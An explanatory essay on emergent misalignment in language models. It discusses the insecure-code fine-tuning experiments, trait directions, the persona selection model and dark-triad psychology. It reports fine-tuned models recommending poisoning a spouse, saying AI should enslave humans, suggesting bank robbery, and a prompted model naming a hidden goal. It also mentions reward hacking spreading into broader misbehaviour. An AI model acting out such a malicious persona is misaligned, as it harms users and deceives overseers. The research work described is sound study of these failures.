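# Trait covariation in human text and personality psychology as a source of correlated misbehavior in language models

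## Correlated misbehavior in language models and the explanation from human text

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When researchers fine-tune a model on a single kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code or giving wrong medical advice, its answers on unrelated topics often become deceptive, callous or criminal as well. This broad misbehavior after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. A vice cluster is a set of undesirable behaviors that rise or fall together in a model.

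One proposed explanation for correlated misbehavior in language models is that they learn trait covariation from human text. Trait covariation means that people, characters or models that are high on one trait tend to be high, or low, on another. Psychologists have found that some bad traits tend to occur in the same people, and a few argue that these traits share a common core, which they call the D factor. People also write about one another as though bad traits occur together, and fictional villains usually have several. A language model learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, so it may have learned these patterns too, and training it to do one bad thing could then lead it to do others. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen by itself or only if the model also comes to represent itself as a bad character.

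### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025. They found it by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The group had been studying how much models can report about their own training. They had fine-tuned a model to prefer risky gambles, using data that never mentioned risk, and the model then described its decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking". For the next test, they adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. They trained several models on these examples, chiefly GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

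The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as intended. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of that code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment, meaning how well its goals and conduct fit human values, at 40. These answers led the researchers to try questions unrelated to programming. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it had not lost all its safeguards. But it also gave harmful replies unlike anything in its 6,000 fine-tuning examples. It suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband, and when asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans.

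The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight free-form questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team picked the eight afterwards for their interesting results but had registered the 48 in advance, so the lower figure is the safer guide to how far the misbehavior spreads. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, as Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 on alignment and was still reasonably coherent. The original GPT-4o almost never produced such answers. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still ordinary, so any explanation has to allow for a model that is only occasionally malicious.

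The control experiments help narrow down the cause. Models that Betley's group fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned, so training on code does not by itself cause the misalignment. The group also tested models that had been jailbroken by fine-tuning, so that they no longer refused harmful requests. These models gave malicious replies to innocent questions far less often than the insecure-code models did, so a loss of refusals does not explain the misalignment either.

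One control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user explained that the code was for a class on security. The answers were nearly identical to the original ones, yet the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Many theorists have relied on this result because it suggests that the misalignment depends on what the code implies about its writer. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset still gives misaligned answers when the prompt contains cues from the training prompts, such as a remark that the task is for educational purposes. The educational framing had therefore confined the misbehavior to certain contexts without preventing it.

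Other groups have since found the effect in some other settings, but not all. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. When the researchers asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to get money, it listed robbing a bank first. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and saw consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Since all 12 had learned from human text, anyone who attributes the effect to human text needs to explain why most of them were not consistently misaligned. Perhaps smaller models learn the relevant patterns less well.

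### Pretraining, fine-tuning and trait directions

A model's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, developers have the model predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of mostly human text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve each prediction. Predicting this text well requires some understanding of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Fine-tuning repeats the training process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into a helpful assistant, and Betley's group used it to partly reverse that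 change.

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the model that Nadaf studied, the list has 5,120 entries, so each internal state can be treated as a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognizable qualities of the text, and these are called trait directions. To find one for cruelty, researchers average the activations over a set of cruel responses and over a set of kind ones, then subtract the second average from the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main uses for a trait direction. Researchers can use the position of the current activations along it to predict how strongly the trait will show in the coming response. They can also strengthen or weaken the trait by adding a multiple of the direction to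 the activations, which is called steering, and the effect grows with the size of the multiple.

Trait directions can overlap. If the cosine of the angle between the directions for lying and cruelty is 0.6, moving the activations one unit along the lying direction also moves them 0.6 units along the cruelty direction. If position along the cruelty direction governs how cruel the output is, training that pushes the model toward lying will also make it somewhat crueler.

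### Correlation, factors and loadings

Psychologists measure a similar kind of overlap across people. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two traits rise and fall together in a group. At 1, a person's score on one trait fixes the score on the other along a rising straight line; at 0, it is no help in drawing such a line. Suppose a psychologist measures three vices in a large group and gets these (invented) results:

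| Trait | Correlation with lying | Correlation with cruelty | Correlation with cheating | Loading on the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Cruelty | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| Cheating | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.6 |

A factor is an unobserved dimension that accounts for what several measures have in common, and in a one-factor model a trait's loading is its correlation with that dimension. The model treats each standardized score as *x* = λ*g* + *e*, where *g* is the person's position on the factor, λ is the loading and *e* is the part specific to that trait. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with *g*, the correlation between two traits equals the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for lying and 0.7 for cruelty, that correlation is 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the trait's variation that the factor accounts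 for, which is 64% for lying and 36% for cheating. A single factor that accounts for what many measures share is called a general factor.

A one-factor model of three traits has three loadings to adjust and only three correlations to match, so it can fit most sets of positive correlations perfectly. A good fit here is therefore no evidence that *g* exists in anyone's mind. Similar correlations could arise if lying led people to cheat, or if raters disliked certain individuals and rated them worse on every trait.

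A correlation across people also does not show what would happen if one person changed. At a correlation of 0.48, a reasonable guess is that a stranger who lies two standard deviations more than average will cheat about one standard deviation more than average. It does not follow that teaching an honest person to lie will make that person cheat. The explanation from human text works only if the correlation across people becomes a pattern of change within one model.

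If correlated misbehavior comes from trait covariation in human text, vices closely related to the trained one should increase more than distant ones. Schreiber and Goldstein's results for GPT-4o roughly fit this pattern. After the model was trained on insecure code, its misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 on their general benchmark, and they suggest that handing over vulnerable code without saying so is itself close to deception. However, the tests differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

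### Four claims in a chain

The explanation from human text amounts to four claims, and each can fail:

1. Vices covary in people, or at least in what people write about people.
2. Pretraining text carries that pattern.
3. The model learns the pattern from the text.
4. Because the model has learned it, narrow training on one vice raises the others.

A language model learns about people only from their writing. If liars were no crueler than anyone else but people widely believed they were, a model could learn that association and behave accordingly. Findings about how people actually behave are therefore relevant to the explanation only to the extent that writers have recorded that behavior or share mistaken ideas about it.

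A correlation between traits found in questionnaires might be weak or missing in the pretraining text that matters for a given experiment, because text is a skewed record of how people behave. Novelists write about charming thieves, most programming forums contain no moral commentary, and developers filter the training data.

There is direct evidence that models learn the pattern. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared how 385 traits relate to one another in human judgments and in a model, and the two sets of relations correlated at 0.765. But a model could learn these relations as information about people in general, and use them in a story or a quiz, without them governing how it answers a user.

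Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI and worked on the original study, defended the step from knowledge to behavior in a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He argued that an assistant that is good at everything except Python, where it is malicious, would be "a very weird personality" with no counterpart in the pretraining data, so a generally bad assistant is the more probable fit. He added that his group has no full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits that don't spread to other behavior.

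*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers some support for the explanation from human text. It reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the broad solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. This is what one would expect if vices were already linked inside the model, though it does not show that human text linked them. The paper also reports that experts in a survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

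Correlated misbehavior also has rival explanations. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with no harmful content. The more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became, and in mathematics the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. The paper points to the inconsistency between what the model now states and what it still treats as true, though one could also say that the training taught lying and that lying brought the traits that usually accompany it. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks, a form of reward hacking, can also go on to wider misbehavior, which is consistent with the four claims but also with other explanations.

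### Shared direction, inferred character and self-representation

Talk of a model's "evil persona" runs together three things that the evidence may or may not support separately.

The simplest explanation is that different kinds of misbehavior share an internal direction, and the model need not represent a character who has all these vices. Training on insecure code moves the model along whatever directions help it write insecure code, and some of those directions also affect its advice about money or marriage. Nadaf calls a version of this the accumulation account, in which the breadth of the misbehavior is a by-product of optimization. Human text could still be responsible if vices that occur together in text ended up with overlapping directions in the model.

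When a model infers a character, it holds information about what sort of author or speaker is producing the text and uses it to predict how that speaker would go on. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small example using an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author: some believe the statements in set A, some believe those in set B, and some believe everything in both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no labels to show who wrote what. A simple readout of the network's internal state early in an article still identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed the starting state to the average for A-type authors, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had no consistent beliefs of its own across samples and could only imitate an author who did.

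A fine-tuned chatbot might work the same way. Six thousand examples of undisclosed security holes are evidence about the assistant who wrote them, and the model may adjust its picture of that assistant. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is a theory of this type. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) puts the idea as a question: "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on"? The educational control fits this explanation well, since the same code implies something different about its author when the user has asked for teaching material.

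Self-representation is internal information that the model treats as being about itself and that affects what it does. It is more demanding than a shared direction or an inferred author, neither of which requires the model to recognize its own output. Researchers can test for parts of self-representation. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick their own summary of an article out of a pair. Fine-tuning on data that causes emergent misalignment usually reduced the models' accuracy to about chance.

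The phrase "without self-representation" excludes only self-representation, so it still covers an account in which the model infers a malicious author and continues in that author's voice. It also covers an account based only on overlapping directions. The distinction is hard to apply to chatbots because their assistant character says "I". Using the first person does not establish self-representation, since a novelist can write "I" for a murderer. Evidence for self-representation would need to show that the model ties the information to itself, and that changing this tie changes its behavior while its knowledge of other characters stays the same.

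Self-ratings do not meet that standard. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful than they did before fine-tuning, much as Betley's model gave itself 40 out of 100. A model with self-representation might do this, but so would a model imitating a bad assistant, or one with a direction that makes every answer more harmful. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that such a report can be an expression of the persona and may not describe the model's internal state.

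## How correlated traits could spread misbehavior without a model of the self

The explanation from human text requires a mechanism that turns a correlation across people into a change within one model. Two simple candidates are a common factor behind several vices and an overlap between the internal directions that control them. Neither requires the model to represent itself. The best-known alternative is the persona selection model, in which fine-tuning changes the network's representation of a character called the Assistant. The three explanations are more similar than they appear, and it takes some care to find experiments for which they predict different results.

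### One common factor

Suppose a model can write in the voices of many characters, and each character's score *x* on a vice follows the one-factor equation *x* = λ*g* + *e*, where *g* is something like general badness. Scores are in standard deviations (SD) from the mean and follow a bell curve, so 2.3% of the characters score above 2 on cruelty.

If lying and cruelty both have loadings of 0.7, their correlation *r* is 0.49. For a character who scores exactly 2 on lying, the best estimate of *g* is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the best estimate of the cruelty score is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, or 2*r*. Characters with this lying score vary around that estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), or 0.87, so about 12% of them score above 2 on cruelty, roughly five times the share in the whole population. If *r* is 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.4 and the share to about 5%.

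These figures describe what an observer can infer about a character from one vice. Fine-tuning is an intervention, and its effect on cruelty depends on which part of the equation it moves. In every row of this table, lying rises by 2 SD and the two vices have equal loadings:

| What fine-tuning moves | Average rise in cruelty | Chance of cruelty above 2 SD if *r* = 0.49 | Same chance if *r* = 0.2 |
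|---|---|---|---|
| Only the part specific to lying | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Both parts, as an observer would infer | 2*r* SD | 12% | 5% |
| Only the common factor | 2 SD | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, a weak correlation does not limit the spread. If only *g* can change, it has to change enough to produce the whole rise in lying, and that change also increases cruelty.

Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training, gives some reason to expect the middle row, because it makes the largest changes where they have the most effect. If the part specific to lying is 0.71*u*, where *u* has a standard deviation of 1 like *g*, then raising *g* by one unit raises lying by 0.7, and raising *u* by one unit raises it by 0.71. Gradient descent changes *g* and *u* in those proportions, so it reaches a 2 SD rise in lying by raising *g* by 1.4 and *u* by about 1.43. Cruelty then rises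 by 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 SD, which equals the observer's estimate. The match holds for any loadings, but only if *g* and *u* have the same relative scale inside the network as they have among the characters, which is not guaranteed.

### Overlapping directions

The same thing can happen in a model's activations. Call the activations at some point in the network **h**, and suppose that the strength of cruelty in the output depends on **w**·**h**, where **w** is the cruelty direction, with length 1. The dot product **w**·**h** measures how far the activations lie along that direction. Fine-tuning on lying adds α**v** to the activations, where **v** is another direction of length 1 and α is the size of the push. The reading for cruelty becomes

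**w**·(**h** + α**v**) = **w**·**h** + α(**w**·**v**).

Cruelty therefore changes by α times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is unchanged only if they are at right angles. This derivation does not use a representation of a self, or even of a character.

A small change in the reading can make rare behavior much more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful answer has a 1% chance and that the reading sets its log-odds. A push of α = 5 at a cosine of 0.6 adds 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20 and raises the chance from 1% to about 17%. At a cosine of 0.1, the same push raises it only to about 1.6%. So a model could misbehave much more often than before and still give mostly ordinary answers.

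Two directions picked at random in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, positive or negative, so an overlap of 0.6 would not be due to chance. A plausible cause is that overlapping directions represent correlated traits more efficiently. If liars in the pretraining text are usually cruel as well, a network can use one direction for what the two traits share and separate directions for the rest. When the shared and separate directions are all at right angles to one another, the cosine between two vices equals the product of their loadings, which is *r*, and the overlap comes entirely from the common factor.

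Traits that are correlated in text need not have overlapping directions in a network. The network could represent lying and cruelty as orthogonal directions and activate both whenever it processes text about a villain. The two traits would then appear together whenever the model writes about villains, but a push along the lying direction would not increase cruelty. Training would raise both only if it acted earlier in the network, on whatever detects villains.

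Marks and colleagues collect evidence that models have some of the parts the theory requires. Templeton and colleagues found internal features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when the model processes text about people with those traits. Adding these features to the activations made the assistant show the same traits. Chen and colleagues found a direction for "evil" that breaks down into narrower features, including insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, and both prompts and training data can move a model along it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may make the theory look stronger than it is, because current tools may find features left over from pretraining more easily than features that arise later.

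### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the persona selection model in February 2026 and claim no originality for its main ideas. It starts from the network's ability to simulate personas, which include real people, fictional characters, and real and invented AI systems. In their formal statement, pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over these personas, including hypotheses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, then serves as evidence for or against these hypotheses. Each example pairs an input with an output, and a hypothesis gains weight if the Assistant it describes would have produced that output and loses weight otherwise. The result is still a distribution, which each new conversation narrows further.

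To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who slips security holes into code might be malicious, want to sabotage users, or just be sarcastic about everything, so fine-tuning on such code makes all three more likely. Betley's group also trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance stating that the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for both results, which relies on trait covariation: "a person who does one is more likely to do the other".

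Critics of the persona selection model sometimes overlook how limited its claims are. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's behavior. They do not assume that the Assistant is the same in every context, or that the network always stays in character. They also distinguish the Assistant from the network that simulates it. Attributing goals to the Assistant is like attributing goals to a character in a story, while attributing them to the network is more doubtful. The theory therefore requires the network to represent a character, but not itself.

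A network might give deceptive answers without simulating a deceptive character. Marks and colleagues give the example of a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The answers would be the same, but there is no reason to expect cruelty or cheating to follow from the switch to Bob, because a vice can bring others with it only if the network uses that vice to produce the trained behavior.

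### Where the accounts differ

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines latent personas as "collections of correlated propensities" and describes them as bundles of traits that are correlated in pretraining data. If that is all a persona is, "the model adopted a malicious persona" and "the model's bad traits increased together" describe the same event.

Behaviors can spread together in a model without much of a personality behind them, as one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples shows. In a toy experiment, Fabien Roger first trained a model in a way that tied a set of passwords together, then fine-tuned it to output some of them. The model began to output the others too. By the center's definition, the passwords belong to a persona, even though it isn't a character in the ordinary sense. A commenter on the center's essay adds that the voice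 of Wikipedia, which never uses the first person, is presumably a persona as well.

Writers can easily mix talk about characters with talk about directions. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay critical of relying on personas to make superintelligent AI safe, describes helpfulness and harmlessness as real things in "persona-space" that developers can select for fairly easily. This could describe either characters or directions.

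The persona and common-factor accounts can also give the same numbers. If lying and cruelty follow a joint normal distribution across personas with a correlation of 0.49, and training establishes that the Assistant is 2 standard deviations above the mean in lying, Bayesian updating gives the same 12% figure as the common factor. The accounts differ only when a few trait scores don't fully describe a character.

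Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley's group in which a model was trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second Terminator film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. A general factor of badness would not predict this change, since the model was trained only on good behavior. The model had evidently learned about a particular character and its history. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can work through characters, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on insecure code does, because the careless or malicious author of a file-copying function is not a specific, famous character like the Terminator.

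The simpler mechanisms also have trouble explaining behavior tied to a name. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When later told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. A general tendency to answer in German would have appeared under every name. The model must have linked a fact to one character and then used it when playing that character, which is at least a step toward self-representation.

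Both characters and overlapping directions can explain the educational control from the insecure-code experiment. Marks and colleagues explain it in terms of characters by comparing it with a school play: a child whom adults praise for bullying learns to bully, while a child whom they praise for playing a bully learns to act. Overlapping directions can explain the control because gradient descent changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicted the example. If the user has asked for insecure code, the model already gives such code a higher probability, so the push α is smaller and shifts other traits less. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a pair of prompts that make the insecure code equally predictable but imply different motives for writing it.

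The case for a self may be stronger for the newest models. Another commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that models are now trained so much on tasks where they see the results of their own actions that they develop a self-model and a central "I" character. Such a model could still play other roles, as people can, but the "I" character would have a special status. If this is right, results from 2025 chatbots may understate how much self-representation matters in later ones.

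### Careless programmers and base rates

If fine-tuning acts as evidence about a character, its effect should depend on how common each kind of character is. A commenter on the persona selection essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that secure code is hard to write, and that most insecure code comes from otherwise decent people who lack the training to do better. The commenter argued that believers in personas would have had just as easy an explanation if the fine-tuned model had turned out to be a harmless bad programmer. The commenter wanted them to make surprising predictions in advance.

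One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples do not look like honest mistakes, because the assistant inserts security holes for no apparent reason. The commenter disagreed, arguing that programmers often loosen a file's permissions just to make an error message go away, and that competent saboteurs are so rare that even code like this should usually point to incompetence.

The author estimates that about a sixth of the examples in the data add an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. Another example handles patients' insurance data with a Python module whose documentation warns, in a large red box, against using it on untrusted data. In every example, the assistant fills in only a few lines of a template, and those lines contain a security hole.

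In the same comment, the author argued that only the rise over the original model matters. The original model already reflects the rarity of malice, so comparing the two models accounts for the base rate. This is clearly right in one respect, since insecure code only has to be more common among malicious writers than among everyone else for malice to become more probable, however few malicious writers there are. But the author stated the condition too strongly, as malice being more probable than not given the code. The commenter had denied that stronger claim, and the argument doesn't need it.

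But the reply establishes only the direction of the change, and its size depends on how the evidence accumulates. In Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than careless start at 1:99, and that each insecure program is twice as probable from a malicious writer as from a careless one. One program moves the odds to 2:99, or a probability of about 2%, much as the commenter would expect. Ten independent programs multiply the starting odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability of malice to about 91%, so enough evidence pointing the same way can outweigh a low base rate.

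The result depends on the programs being independent, which means that, for a writer of a given type, one security hole does not make the next more or less likely. Real programmers have habits that violate this assumption. Someone who never learned about file permissions will make the same mistake every time, so after the first mistake the other nine are about as likely from that person as from a saboteur. The likelihood ratios for those nine are close to 1, and the odds stay near 2:99. If the ten programs together provide as much information as three independent ones, the odds reach 8:99, a probability of about 7%.

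The real dataset had 6,000 programs. If they were independent evidence at this rate, malice would be almost certain, yet only about 6% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the preregistered questions were misaligned. The examples may largely repeat the same evidence, or the network may update far more weakly than Bayes' rule would require. A malicious character may also give mostly ordinary answers, as a human saboteur would. The persona selection model does not currently specify which explanation is correct, so it cannot predict the 6% figure.

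In Bayesian terms, Evans's argument against an assistant that is malicious only in Python amounts to giving that assistant a very low prior probability. Enough data can overcome a low prior, a difficulty the forum exchange did not address. Suppose this narrow saboteur starts out a million times less probable than a generally malicious assistant, but inserts a vulnerability in every program, while the generally malicious one does so in 80% of them. Each insecure example then favors the narrow saboteur by a factor of 1.25, and after 62 examples it is the more probable of the two. If the generally malicious assistant also sabotaged every program, it would remain a million times more probable. Whether narrow data should produce broad misbehavior therefore depends on exactly which characters the network can represent, and nobody has catalogued them.

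### Predictions that separate the accounts

Every version of the explanation from human text predicts that spillover will follow the correlations in that text. Researchers could measure how traits correlate in a sample of pretraining documents, fine-tune separate copies of a model on different vices, and see which other vices increase. If lying correlates with cruelty at 0.49 and with laziness at 0.2, training on lying should increase cruelty more than twice as much as laziness, with each measured in standard deviations. If spillover bore no relation to the correlations in the text, that would be evidence against the common factor, the overlapping directions learned from text and the persona selection model. A close relation would support all three but would not show which is correct.

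The two explanations differ more sharply in what they predict about incompetence and malice. If a single good–bad factor is at work, incompetence is one more bad trait, so training a model on honest blunders should make it a little crueler. If the model instead infers a character, incompetence can explain the blunders, so they are no longer evidence of malice. One could test this by fine-tuning one model on insecure code with comments that reveal a sincere misunderstanding, and another on the same code without comments. Character inference predicts less cruelty in the model that saw the comments. A single factor predicts about as much in both, provided the comments don't also make the code easier to predict.

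Another test is whether the model's predictions about other people change. Training that pushes the activations toward malice everywhere should also make the nurses and plumbers in the model's stories more malicious, while an update about the Assistant should not affect them. In practice, the two may be hard to distinguish. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which the Assistant likes, and a plan for poisoning a city's water, which it dislikes. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model made the coin land on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. The pretrained version showed no such preference across many variants of the test. One explanation they consider is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes. Slightly more malice in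 other characters would therefore fit either account. If the Assistant changed a great deal and nobody else changed at all, it would be hard to argue that training had pushed the activations toward malice everywhere.

It also matters whether the network draws on text about people or text about AIs. According to Marks and colleagues, one of the first things a network learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, so it should draw heavily on stories about AIs, many of which feature murderous ones. They saw this when they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal. The model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover that its training is very unlikely to have encouraged. If the network relies on what it learned about people in general, changing the human villains in its pretraining text should alter its vice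 clusters as much as changing the same number of AI villains. If AI villains matter far more, the network is using the fact that the Assistant is an AI. The insecure-code model's answers fit both accounts, since it suggested antifreeze in muffins, as a human poisoner might, and enslaving humanity, as machines do in fiction.

Finally, if self-representation drives the misbehavior, the model's description of itself should change before its conduct does, whereas a description that is only a by-product should change at the same time or later. Qureshi reports that when OpenAI repeated the insecure-code study, the model's written reasoning referred to adopting a "bad boy persona". The model had already changed by then, so the remark cannot show which came first, although it sounds like self-representation. Researchers would have to test saved copies from many points in training, and even then a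 questionnaire could detect a shift first simply because it is easier than the behavioral test. Holding the self-description fixed during fine-tuning and checking whether the misbehavior still spreads would be more informative.

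## Questionnaire studies of dark personality traits

Vices may go together in human text because they go together in people. Psychologists have tested whether they do in people mainly with questionnaires, in which people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves. People who admit to one socially harmful trait tend to admit to others. These correlations are well established, but it is much less clear what causes them or how well they predict what people do.

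### The dark triad

*The Dark Triad of personality* (Paulhus and Williams, 2002) introduced the name "dark triad" and compared three unpleasant traits that psychologists had mostly studied separately. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people, with a cynical view of them and a belief that results matter more than principles. A high scorer might agree that they like to get their way through clever manipulation. Narcissism involves grandiosity, entitlement and a wish to dominate. In one typical item, people agree that they must be special because everyone keeps telling them so. Psychopathy combines impulsiveness and thrill-seeking with little empathy or anxiety, and in one of its items people admit that they can be mean to others.

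Narcissism and psychopathy began as psychiatric concepts, so psychologists call the milder versions in ordinary people "subclinical". Machiavellianism instead came from the work of the psychologist Richard Christie, who took statements from Machiavelli's books and found that people reliably differed in how much they agreed with them.

Paulhus and Williams gave 245 psychology students questionnaires on all three traits. Psychopathy and narcissism correlated at 0.50, psychopathy and Machiavellianism at 0.31, and narcissism and Machiavellianism at 0.25. Random error in the answers lowers these correlations, but correcting for it raised the highest only to 0.61. Paulhus and Williams concluded that the traits overlap but are distinct.

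The traits also related differently to other measures. Of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), only low agreeableness correlated with all three. Students also rated how familiar they were with 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist. Narcissistic students were somewhat more inclined to claim familiarity whether or not an item was real (a correlation of 0.17). Machiavellian and psychopathic students were not more inclined to this form of dishonesty.

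Many psychologists now regard narcissism as the member of the triad least closely related to the other two, although the original study does not show this. Fitting a one-factor model to its three correlations gives loadings of 0.79 for psychopathy, 0.64 for narcissism and only 0.39 for Machiavellianism. The evidence about narcissism came later, from larger datasets. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (2012), O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues combined 245 samples with 43,907 people. They found that the three traits were positively related but distinct enough to treat separately, and that all three were associated with misconduct at work. In another meta-analysis, *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), Muris and colleagues found substantial correlations among the traits and were more doubtful that they are distinct. A 2018 meta-analysis by Vize and colleagues compared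 how each trait relates to other traits and outcomes, and found very similar patterns for psychopathy and Machiavellianism but a different one for narcissism. Vize and colleagues suggested that much of the research on Machiavellianism has actually studied a form of psychopathy.

In a German study, narcissism was more loosely tied to the other dark traits than psychopathy or Machiavellianism was. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility*, analyzed questionnaires on nine dark traits that the same people completed in 2014 and 2018. For each trait, they correlated what the other eight had in common in 2014 with that trait in 2018. The correlation was 0.76 for psychopathy and 0.68 for Machiavellianism, but 0.37 for narcissism. Their narcissism questionnaire mostly measured grandiosity and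 a taste for authority, which need not hurt anyone. Other questionnaires concentrate on the hostile side of narcissism, such as putting rivals down, and that side has more in common with the other dark traits.

If language models have learned this pattern, training one to manipulate people should make it crueler than training it to boast would. Experiments that fine-tune models on dark triad items can test this.

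### The D factor and the bifactor model

Psychologists have added many dark traits to the original three, including sadism, spitefulness, greed and moral disengagement, the habit of explaining away one's own wrongdoing. In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all these traits are versions of one underlying disposition, the dark factor of personality, or D. They describe it as a general tendency to maximize one's own utility while disregarding, accepting or malevolently provoking harm to others, accompanied by beliefs that serve as justifications. Utility here can mean money, status, pleasure or a feeling of superiority.

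Suppose a man sells a car that he knows has bad brakes. He might give no thought to the buyer, he might realize that the buyer could crash and not care, or he might enjoy the idea. All three attitudes count as D, as does a belief that makes the sale seem acceptable, such as the belief that anyone who buys a car without checking it deserves what they get. People high in D have some belief that makes their behavior seem acceptable to them, but the belief can differ from person to person.

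The statistical model behind D extends the one-factor model. Two questions about sadism usually correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a question about greed, and a single factor has trouble accounting for this. A bifactor model therefore adds a separate factor for each trait:

*x* = *aD* + *bS* + *e*

Here *x* is a person's answer to one item, *D* replaces *g*, and *S* is the person's position on a factor specific to the trait the item is meant to measure. The loadings are *a* and *b*, and *e* now belongs to a single item. The model assumes that *D* and all the specific factors are uncorrelated with one another.

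Suppose that every item has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3. An item about sadism and an item about greed share only *D*, so they correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two items about sadism also share *S*, which adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and raises their correlation to 0.45. *D* accounts for 0.36 of that 0.45, or 80% of what the sadism items have in common. Researchers call this figure the explained common variance. It can make *D* seem more important than it is, because in this example *D* accounts for only 36% of the variation in people's answers to any one item, while *e* accounts for 55%.

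The specific factors are harder to interpret than the general one. The *S* factor for sadism is whatever the sadism items still share once *D* has been removed, and it may not much resemble sadism. *Examining the Effects of Controlling for Shared Variance among the Dark Triad* (Miller, Lynam and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem, which dark triad researchers have long debated.

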